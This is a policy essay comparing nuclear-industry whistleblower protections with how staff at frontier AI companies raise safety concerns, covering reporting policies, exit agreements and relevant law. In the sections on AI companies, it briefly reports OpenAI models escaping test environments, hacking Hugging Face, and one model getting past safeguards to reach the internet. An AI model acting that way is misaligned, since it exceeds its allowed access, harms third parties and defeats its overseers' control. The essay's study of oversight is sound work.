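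Staff had seen warning signs for years. They had found boric acid on the head during several earlier shutdowns, and by 2000 the deposits were rust-coloured and so hard that workers used crowbars on them. Rust particles kept clogging the radiation monitors' filters, so staff had to change the filters far more often than usual. In the early 1990s, engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head so that people could inspect and clean the head properly, but managers kept postponing the work.

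Staff recorded many of the problems in the reporting system, so fear was probably not the main reason the plant kept running. Managers blamed the acid on leaking joints higher up, a familiar and less dangerous fault, and treated the clogged filters as a separate maintenance problem. In 2000 they restarted the reactor before workers had finished cleaning the head. FirstEnergy later investigated and concluded that management had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required. The Union of Concerned Scientists blamed both ignoring workers and retaliating against them, but ignoring them seems to have done more damage here.

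The NRC did not stop the plant either. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube, the agency asked the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but then let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general found that the NRC made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

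Surveys of the workforce after the discovery showed that some employees had also kept concerns to themselves. Some feared retaliation or doubted that management would act on them. Survey results improved at first, but in November 2003, after more than a year of attention from the company and the NRC, a survey showed confidence falling again in several departments, including operations. The NRC allowed the reactor to restart in March 2004 and required outside assessments of its safety culture for the next five years.

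AI developers should worry about this kind of failure even if their staff feel free to speak. If engineers log odd behaviour by a model and managers file each instance as a separate minor bug, a good hotline and a strict ban on retaliation will not help much.

### Do the rules come too late?

Lawyers for whistleblowers doubted the nuclear approach from the beginning. In *Response to NRC Review Team Proposal for Protecting Whistleblowers from Retaliation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, Colapinto and Kohn (1994) argued that a policy statement would not reduce retaliation and might make it harder to prove. Nearly every nuclear utility, including those with the worst records, already had a written policy encouraging staff to raise concerns. When employees sued, companies cited these policies as evidence that they had no motive to retaliate, and an official NRC statement would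 give them another document to cite.

Almost everyone who had reported a problem and then commented to the review team described a bad experience with an employee concerns program. Colapinto and Kohn argued that these programs usually worked as an investigative arm of the company's lawyers and misled employees by appearing independent. They wanted the NRC to use its licensing powers against bad employers and to make companies prove that they had undone the chilling effect.

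They had clients to represent, and they were wrong on some points. For example, GAO's figures contradict their claim that the Labor Department's investigators consistently met the 30-day limit. But their main complaint, that the regime leaves the employee to bear the harm first, is hard to dispute. A company can dismiss an engineer in a day, but she needed a hearing to get her job back, and GAO found that cases took an average of two and a half years from reaching a judge to the final ruling. By then she may have left the industry, and everyone at the plant knows how long her case took. A frontier developer would probably replace its models several times during a delay that long.

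Some people who reported problems trusted the regulator no more than their employer. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC that many of its sources did not believe the agency would keep their identities secret, and that some had never heard back about their allegations.

The best reply to the critics is that the NRC's power changes how companies behave before a case reaches a judge. GAO interviewed officials from companies that ran 52 of the country's 110 reactors. Some feared that a series of complaints, whatever their merit, would prompt a plant-wide NRC investigation, alarm shareholders and perhaps threaten the plant's survival. Managers said they consulted lawyers and senior colleagues before disciplining anyone who had complained. One company moved a well-known complainant to a desk job to avoid further charges of retaliation, which annoyed his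 co-workers.

The managers offered these stories as evidence of an overbearing system, but to an employee they would look more like deterrence. The same officials said that internal channels, including concerns programs, resolved thousands of concerns a year. Fear of the NRC probably gave managers a reason to use those channels, though the interviews don't prove that it was why companies built them. That fear also gave managers a reason to settle quietly, which may help the employee but leave her colleagues and the public uninformed.

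Fines seem to have played a small part in protecting people who speak up. Several people told GAO in 1997 that a $100,000 penalty did not deter companies, and some said that only shutting a plant did. The Davis-Besse case supports their view. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the agency's largest fine, but the two-year shutdown cost the company hundreds of millions.

Employees' reports have also prevented harm. The NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after hearing concerns about inattentive operators, and it stopped work at a New Jersey irradiation company after an employee revealed that safety interlocks had been bypassed. The agency also first learned from employees about several safety problems that affected many reactors, including defective fire barriers. It acted on these reports, though the people who made them may have suffered for doing so.

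### The NRC since 2025

These protections depend on a regulator that companies take seriously and employees trust, and the NRC's position has weakened. In May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders directing the NRC to cut its workforce, approve reactors faster and rewrite many of its safety rules. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. In September the two Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that they too might lose their jobs if they went against the president, including over safety rules.

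The NRC must now send new rules for review to an office under Russell Vought, the president's budget director. The White House says all agencies have to do this, but it is new for an independent regulator. ProPublica obtained records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, now the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

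Between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026, 443 employees left the agency and 57 joined. The losses were particularly heavy among staff who oversee the safety of reactors and nuclear materials, and among those with at least ten years' service.

Some of those who remain described a chilling effect inside the NRC. They told ProPublica that colleagues were afraid they would lose their jobs if they disagreed, and one said that people "think twice" before raising anything that the industry or the White House might dislike. These accounts are anonymous and come from an agency in upheaval. Supporters of the changes say that the NRC had become too slow, and Congress had also pressed it to speed up in a law that President Biden signed in 2024. Still, a plant worker deciding whether to call the NRC now has reason to wonder whether its staff feel free to act on the call.

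The Labor Department has proposed moving most of OSHA's whistleblower programs to a civil rights office in fiscal 2027, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. OSHA would keep only whistleblower cases under its own workplace safety law, so nuclear complaints would presumably move too.

The 1996 policy statement appears to be still in force. In November 2025, the NRC's web page on safety-conscious work environments still presented the statement and the 2005 guidance as current. In a notice above them, the agency said it was rescinding or revising guidance posted there, but the notice covered only guidance on diversity programs and gender that conflicts with two executive orders on those subjects. The NRC last reviewed the text about the policy in January 2023, so the page is not strong evidence of what today's commissioners think of it. They could withdraw the policy statement without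 asking Congress, but only Congress could repeal Section 211.

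## Can staff at frontier AI companies raise safety concerns today?

Staff at the leading AI companies often raise safety concerns, and some now do so publicly under their own names. There is much less evidence that managers act on these concerns. In the best-documented recent case, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its model tests properly, and the executives continued anyway to meet release dates. A few months later, OpenAI models escaped from their tests and attacked another company.

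An NRC reviewer at a nuclear plant would ask whether staff raise concerns, whether managers listen, whether anything changes as a result, and whether anyone suffers for raising them. For AI companies, the evidence on these questions comes mainly from news reports, the companies' own policies and advocacy groups, so the answers are less certain than those from an inspection.

### Speaking in public

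In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees at several AI companies about the reaction. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Six people told the Times that staff were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards.

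Some people who kept their jobs also spoke publicly, making remarks that few employers in other industries would tolerate. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

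But these were mostly warnings about AI in general, and the companies' leaders said similar things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could do "grievous harm to the world". Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. An employee who agrees with the chief executive doesn't do much to test whether the company tolerates criticism. Steele came closest to criticising her employer, since OpenAI is one of the companies she wanted to slow down. A better test would be an employee saying publicly that her company had skipped a specific check on a specific model.

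People who make more pointed accusations tend to do so anonymously or when they are leaving. Coxon was leaving, and so was David Robinson when he published his essay on OpenAI's culture the next month. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns, has collected cases from frontier AI and large technology companies. It found six people who gave their names and 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously. AIWI thinks anonymous reporting through journalists now far outpaces public disclosure.

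AIWI adds that in most of these cases, people raised the concern inside the company first and usually went outside only after that failed. These cases don't show how often internal reporting fails, because people whose managers fix the problem have no reason to go outside the company.

Fear of the employer is only one reason for silence. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that for a long time people had kept quiet because they were scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. A ban on retaliation would not reduce that fear.

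### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. On 29 September The New York Times reported that staff had warned executives about the testing months earlier. The article, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

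Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests needed to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. According to the workers, OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

The reporters saw the emails themselves, so the exchange is hard to dismiss. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it relies on anonymous employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly about sensitive matters. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He also said that it recognised a need to move faster on security. He did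 not dispute the emails in the reply the Times reported.

The warning may seem more convincing in hindsight than it did at the time. Executives at a company like OpenAI presumably hear many worries that come to nothing, and the article doesn't establish that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. An NRC reviewer would care more about why the executives went ahead. If they had judged the risk to be small and explained why, they would have done much of what the NRC expects, even if their judgement was wrong. But the reply the Times describes was about the release schedule. It resembles the thinking at Davis-Besse, where managers put production first.

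The Times also reports that, according to two employees, workers had been raising concerns about the testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used for day-to-day safety. The employees said the company brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly each time.

Outside security researchers, who can give their names more easily than staff can, had similar complaints. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security risks, reported a bug that exposed users' private chat logs on a compromised device. He said his report languished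 in the official reporting program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, after which OpenAI fixed the bug. Pusateri said OpenAI acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported.

Wardle's experience illustrates a problem the NRC would recognise: a formal channel that works only for people who know whom to call. However, outsiders' reports about software bugs are not the same as staff warnings about a model.

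OpenAI has since changed course. It slowed some development, and in September it paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got past new safeguards and reached the internet. On 28 September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. This is strong evidence that staff at an AI company can influence a major decision. But by then the company had faced a public attack and several other incidents, so its executives probably needed little persuading. The two employees who wrote the emails had no disaster to point to. A policy on raising concerns is most useful in their situation, because the company can still prevent the harm.

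### What the companies' policies promise

In October 2024, after a public dispute over its restrictive agreements with staff, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. It replaced the three-page original with a much more detailed version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, outside workers and anyone else who provides services to the company. The Right to Warn letter called for companies to include former employees, but they appear only in the policy's appendix for the European Union.

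Parts of OpenAI's policy resemble the NRC's. The company expects managers to foster an environment where people feel safe speaking up. Its definition of retaliation includes action meant to discourage others from raising concerns, which is close to the NRC's idea of a chilling effect. Staff may also report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first.

But OpenAI treats a safety concern quite differently from a report of misconduct:

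| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, and health and safety risks in the workplace | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society |
| Where to take it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Usually ordinary discussion at work, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
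| What the company does | Gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy | Checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
| Feedback | An acknowledgement within two business days as a target, normally an update within 30 days, and a follow-up about the outcome | Notice that the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

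At OpenAI, an employee who reports a colleague for fraud can expect an investigation and a timetable, but one who reports that a model is dangerous gets a review of how the company is making the decision. OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation. It treats a safety concern as a misconduct report only if the concern involves a breach of the law or an intentional breach of the company's safety policies.

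OpenAI lists weaknesses in monitoring among its examples of safety concerns, and it says that staff should often raise such concerns through normal business channels, as the two employees did in their emails. If they had gone to Compliance, the team that manages the Integrity Line, after the executives replied, Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives had the authority to decide and had read the warning, so Compliance could have closed the review without anyone reconsidering the tests. It could also have passed the matter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy does not require it to.

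OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for this approach. Evaluating a safety concern can take a lot of context, and people can disagree about one in good faith. A compliance officer is in no position to overrule researchers on how closely to monitor a model, but she could ask the people who made the decision to send written reasons to the employee who objected. OpenAI doesn't promise that, although the NRC's definition of a good work environment includes both resolving concerns and giving feedback.

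As described, OpenAI's anonymous channel, the Integrity Line, seems reasonably strong. It takes spoken and written reports, and Compliance can ask follow-up questions without learning who the sender is. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify the sender. It is harder to prevent identification through a report's details, which could reveal who wrote it because only a few people may know how the company is monitoring a particular test.

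AIWI, in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy. AIWI counted 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly addressed in the new version. The 2024 version had relied heavily on the company's lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. The new version partly fixed this by giving Compliance the central role.

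AIWI still found no right of appeal, and no stated way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to take the matter directly to the board committee. It also couldn't tell how independent Compliance was from Legal, HR and the executives, and it found no promise of the monthly progress updates that California's SB 53 requires. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them into the policy, but an employee deciding whether to report couldn't tell from reading it.

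Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of its most capable models. Anthropic had not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct. Employees, board members and, apparently, outside research partners and testing organisations can use the channel, and they can report anonymously. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

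The Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to receive reports because he should know the RSP well enough to recognise a breach. But if the company has failed to follow the RSP, he also has a stake in whether the report is upheld. Nuclear employee concerns programs are meant to avoid this conflict of interest by staying outside line management.

Anthropic writes the RSP and can change it. Because of the narrow scope, staff can no longer report a breach of a commitment once the company has removed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause in version 3.0 of the RSP. A nuclear licensee cannot shrink the list of reportable problems in this way, because the NRC controls the rules.

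Anthropic's staff have other places to raise concerns. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic also described protections for people who report outside the company. AIWI's initial review of the RSP policy mentions no reply deadlines or route of appeal, though it was not a full evaluation. AIWI credited Anthropic as the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own system, including through external reviews.

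The other companies are harder to judge. In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their policies. In survey answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. The institute's 2026 index gave Meta's policy reasonable scores for quality, but concluded that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent.

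AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish these documents, and argues that they contain procedures, not trade secrets. One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. After that letter, employees there could reasonably wonder how the company would respond to a complaint from one of them.

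### Are people punished?

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed her dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and said it had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues are arguing for stronger whistleblower laws, so they have a reason to see the case as part of a pattern. They don't claim to know that it was retaliation, but they object that almost nobody could prove it.

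The public evidence is inconclusive. The timing is suspicious, but people who raise safety concerns can also commit misconduct. A company that ignored a discrimination complaint because the accused had objected to a product would fail the person who complained.

A nuclear worker in her position could have filed a Section 211 complaint, which places a comparatively light burden of proof on employees. The NRC could also have asked the company what it was doing to reassure her colleagues. OpenAI has given a reason for the dismissal, which is part of what the NRC advises, but her former colleagues have only each side's account. The dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 raises separate questions about trade secrets.

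Staff probably fear subtle retaliation more commonly than dismissal. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, quotes a survey in which one anonymous insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. OpenAI's policy forbids subtle retaliation, such as isolating someone or singling them out. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could quietly punish someone in a performance review. An investigator would then have to decide whether the feedback was honest.

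Talking to journalists carries a more obvious risk. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to the media as an example of misconduct, so the employees who described the ignored warnings to the Times may have exposed themselves to discipline. The policy would have protected them if they had told a government agency the same thing in good faith.

AIWI warns staff that internal reporting can be dangerous too, and advises them to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards to people who report financial wrongdoing. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but people who had done so accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. This comparison is less alarming than it looks, because managers can retaliate only against people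 they know or suspect have spoken, and they often find out from an internal report. The figures also come from finance, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for AI.

### What nobody has measured

A few emails and one disputed dismissal can't show how 1,000 other employees feel about speaking up. Nobody seems to survey staff at the frontier developers regularly and independently, and if the companies survey their own staff, they don't appear to publish the results.

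The Future of Life Institute comes closest to regular monitoring. Its index includes an indicator for each company's reporting culture and record on whistleblowing, and its questionnaire has 16 questions about whistleblowing policies. But the companies themselves answer the questionnaire, and they may not know that their staff are afraid to raise concerns, or may not want to say so. Five of the nine companies replied for the 2026 edition.

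AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier companies and reported that a large share did not know about or did not understand their company's reporting system. One person in its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on how to report internally. If that is true, the training would discourage people from using the channel it explains. AIWI does not say on its campaign page how many people it asked, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than average. Their answers suggest problems that companies should check for, but do not show how common those problems are.

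Published counts of reports would also help. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to them, how many are anonymous, and how many of the people who report later leave. When it compared OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, none published this information. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, which suggests the request is reasonable. Readers would need to interpret the AI companies' numbers as carefully as the NRC's counts of allegations.

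AIWI and Coventry University have also designed a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks whether people know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company evaluates the concerns it receives. AIWI plans to publish a report.

AIWI has to protect the survey's respondents while keeping impostors out, and these aims conflict. The survey will include trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. AIWI also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey to help detect false answers, yet it promises to collect no metadata. A nervous employee who notices this contradiction might abandon the survey.

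Respondents don't have to say where they work, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. That should make people more willing to answer, but it also means a regulator could learn from the results that fear is common across the industry and still not know which company to visit first.

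## Can a contract stop an employee from talking to a regulator?

A nuclear company may not use a contract to stop its staff from talking to the NRC. AI developers are less restricted. Several American laws limit what they can put in an exit agreement, but each law covers only certain reports to certain people, and a departing researcher might need a lawyer to work out which of her promises still bind her.

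Section 50.7(f) of the NRC's reactor regulations bans contract terms that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity, such as reporting a possible violation to the NRC. The ban covers any agreement that affects pay or other conditions of employment, including one that settles a retaliation complaint. The equivalent rule for nuclear material, Section 70.7(f), had the same wording in July 2026.

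Section 50.7(f) prohibits contract terms that discourage an employee from talking to the NRC, even if they don't forbid it. Suppose a contract lets an engineer call the NRC only after giving the company's lawyers a week's notice. She can still call, but she probably won't. The company breaks the rule by including such a term, even if it never tries to enforce it.

### Joseph Macktal's settlement

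The NRC wrote the rule after learning of a settlement at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas. The Fifth Circuit recounted the history in *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991). Joseph Macktal was an electrician for Brown & Root, the contractor building the plant. Between October 1985 and January 1986 he visited SAFETEAM, the company's in-house program for investigating safety concerns, six times. On 2 January 1986 the company gave him a report on his absences and early departures, which came to 15 days in the previous year. He replied that managers were applying the absence policy more strictly to him because he had identified safety problems, and he asked to be relieved of his duties until government agencies had resolved the matter. Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

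Macktal filed a retaliation complaint. Labor Department investigators found it lacked merit, so he asked for a hearing. On the day it was held, the judge encouraged both sides to settle. Brown & Root agreed to pay $35,000, of which Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000. He later alleged that the lawyers had threatened to drop him and charge him $12,000 if he refused to settle.

In paragraph 3 of the agreement, Macktal promised not to testify voluntarily in any proceeding about the safe operation of the plant, and to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena. His own lawyers promised not to call him as a witness or encourage anyone else to. Comanche Peak did not yet have its operating licence, so the company was paying him to stay away from the hearings where his evidence might have mattered most.

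The NRC did not object at first. In December 1988 the commissioners wrote that they saw no violation of federal law or NRC regulations, according to *NRC Knew of whistle-Blower Payment* (Peterson, 1989). A Senate subcommittee then investigated and found a second deal at the same plant, in which the contractor Gibbs & Hill had paid an employee $30,000. By May 1989 an NRC spokesman was saying the agency had "backed off a little" from its original position.

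By then the NRC had also told nuclear companies to search their files for similar agreements. In their first replies, the companies reported more than a dozen with restrictive or questionable language, some of which settled ordinary lawsuits unrelated to the nuclear retaliation law. The companies had to tell the affected employees that they could disregard the restrictions.

Undoing Macktal's own agreement took much longer. In November 1989 the Secretary of Labor struck out paragraph 3, approved everything else and dismissed the case. Macktal appealed, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit held that the Secretary had no power to rewrite the deal. The statute required the employee, the company and the Secretary all to consent to a settlement, so the Secretary had to accept the whole agreement or reject it. The court also held that Macktal could not withdraw his consent while the Secretary was reviewing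 the deal, and it agreed that financial hardship from losing a job was not enough to void a settlement with the employer.

In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root, Inc.* (1993), Labor Secretary Robert Reich rejected the whole agreement. Brown & Root had argued that paragraph 3 no longer mattered because the company had waived any right to stop Macktal from talking to the NRC. Reich pointed out that the waiver might not cover other agencies, but he was more concerned about other whistleblowers. If he approved the agreement, they might conclude that employers could legitimately use such language, because they would not know the details that supposedly made it harmless here.

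Macktal then had to go back to a judge, almost seven years after agreeing to settle. The judge recommended dismissing his complaint, whose merits the U.S. Department of Labor later wrote it had reached only after more than a decade of "tangential disputes". The recommendation does not justify paragraph 3, because an employee can have a weak retaliation claim and still know something that a licensing board should hear.

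### How the NRC drafted the ban

The NRC's rulemaking file, *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989), records that 36 of the 43 people and organisations that commented on the first draft opposed it. None was satisfied with it as written, although nearly all supported its aim. The NRC dropped a requirement for licensees to review their contractors' settlements in advance but kept the ban, and the final rule took effect in April 1990.

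Some commenters wanted to allow restrictions as long as the employee had at least one way to reach the NRC. A Labor Department ruling had just made this hard to defend. The Gibbs & Hill agreement expressly let the employee, Polizzi, take all his safety concerns to the NRC and stopped him only from volunteering as a witness, but the Secretary of Labor still found the restriction unenforceable. The NRC concluded that it could not write guidance separating good restrictions from bad ones, so it banned them all.

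For the same reason, it decided not to require every contract to include a sentence preserving the right to go to the NRC. Such a sentence had not made Polizzi's agreement acceptable. A similar sentence in an AI company's contracts may not be enough either, because an employee who reads it alongside two pages of threats may believe the threats.

One commenter suggested a policy statement instead of a rule. The NRC saw no advantage in that, although it later chose a policy statement for the work environment as a whole. The difference makes sense because an inspector can decide whether a gag clause is lawful by reading it, but needs interviews and judgement to tell whether a workforce is frightened.

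The NRC declined to extend the ban to communications with anyone but itself, so the ban does not give nuclear workers a general right to talk to journalists. It also covers only agreements connected with employment. Commissioner James Curtiss supported the rule reluctantly because he saw no logical reason for that limit. He argued that if the NRC needs safety information, it should not matter whether the person who has it was ever an employee. His objection applies with some force to AI, where outside testers may learn a great deal about a model under contracts that are not employment agreements.

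### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a broader gag clause than Macktal's. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity they had already earned.

Brown & Root had offered Macktal new money, whereas OpenAI's staff risked losing equity they already regarded as theirs, which for some was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, has said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. A promise never to criticise OpenAI would also have lasted far longer than any hearing about a single plant.

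After Piper's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. She also reported that the company had given some departing staff only seven days to sign. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual.

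That exception could matter because people who can get a company to make a mutual promise are presumably often senior, and senior people may know the most about how the company makes safety decisions.

OpenAI also had leverage over former staff through its control of equity sales. Because it was a private company, they could usually sell their equity only when OpenAI arranged a sale, and its documents let it decide who could take part. A former employee who kept all her equity could still fear that criticizing the company would stop her from selling it. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike in these sales.

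In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for reporting. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action over the complaint.

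OpenAI now tells staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that they may go to an outside authority without informing the company first. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had used non-disparagement terms in some past exit agreements, but said it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Meta took a harder line with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who published a critical memoir in 2025. An arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because her severance agreement included a non-disparagement promise. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Her book was not mainly about AI safety, but her case shows that a non-disparagement clause can restrict what a person tells the public even if it does not stop her from testifying to Congress.

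### One exit agreement, five sets of rules

Consider a researcher at a California developer whose job is to test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. She believes that the company released a model after skipping a test it had publicly promised to run. She resigns, and her exit agreement contains these terms:

1. She will not disclose confidential information to anyone without the company's written consent.
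2. She will never disparage the company.
3. She will notify the legal department before contacting a government agency.
4. She gives up any award for reporting misconduct.
5. If she breaks any of these promises, she loses her vested equity.

Under a rule like Section 50.7(f), with an AI regulator in place of the NRC, the company could not use the first, second, third or fifth term to obstruct her report, because each would at least discourage her from making it. The NRC addressed something close to the third term when commenters raised concerns about commercially sensitive information. It wrote that employers should at most ask employees to tell the NRC that the material might be proprietary. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the fourth term, because the nuclear law gives employees no award to waive.

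Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban explicitly includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information covered by lawyers' duties to their clients.

The SEC brought its first case under this rule in 2015 against KBR, the successor to Brown & Root. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline or fire them for discussing the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC didn't know of anyone the warning had kept from reporting, but KBR paid $130,000 to settle.

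Later cases cover the rest of the researcher's agreement fairly well. In 2016 BlueLinx, a building-products company, paid $265,000 over severance agreements that required people to notify its lawyers and to give up SEC awards. The same year NeuStar, a technology company, paid $180,000 over a non-disparagement clause that expressly covered communications with the SEC. A former employee who broke it could lose all but $100 of her severance pay. In 2023 the SEC also penalised Monolith Resources, a private company, for making departing staff waive SEC awards. The Monolith case is relevant because most frontier developers have been private for much of their history, and staff might easily assume that securities law did not apply to their employer.

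The rule's weakness is its narrow subject matter. It protects the researcher's report to the SEC that the company misled investors about its testing, but not her report to a biosecurity agency that the model is dangerous, even if both describe the same skipped test. She could try to present every safety concern as one about investors, but some would not fit, and the SEC's staff are not experts on biological weapons. Enforcement also depends on the SEC, because employees generally cannot sue under this rule.

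California's SB 53 comes closest to the nuclear ban. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, or that retaliates against her for doing so. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

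The researcher has a good case on both grounds. The law covers employees whose jobs involve assessing the relevant risks, as hers does. A company that skips a test promised in its published safety framework may also have broken the transparency rules. The company therefore could not use the confidentiality term to stop her from going to the attorney general. Taking away her equity for going there would look like retaliation.

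The notice requirement is harder to challenge under SB 53, which forbids contracts that "prevent" a disclosure. The company could argue that a phone call to its lawyers prevents nothing. The NRC's phrase "otherwise discourage" would leave much less room for that argument. SB 53's definition of a covered employee also doesn't expressly mention former employees, so the company might claim that the employee's protection ended when she left. A court might well reject that reading, because it would let an exit agreement silence her when no other contract could, but she would have to put her savings at risk to find out.

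An older California law, section 12964.5 of the Government Code (expanded in 2021), limits exit agreements in every industry. An employer may not use one to stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If the agreement includes a non-disparagement term, it must state that she remains free to discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so.

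Unlike the nuclear rule, this law does not limit an employee to talking to a regulator. But it is narrower in that it covers only conduct that is unlawful or that she has reason to think is unlawful. If a company releases a dangerous model without breaking any law, this section gives her little help.

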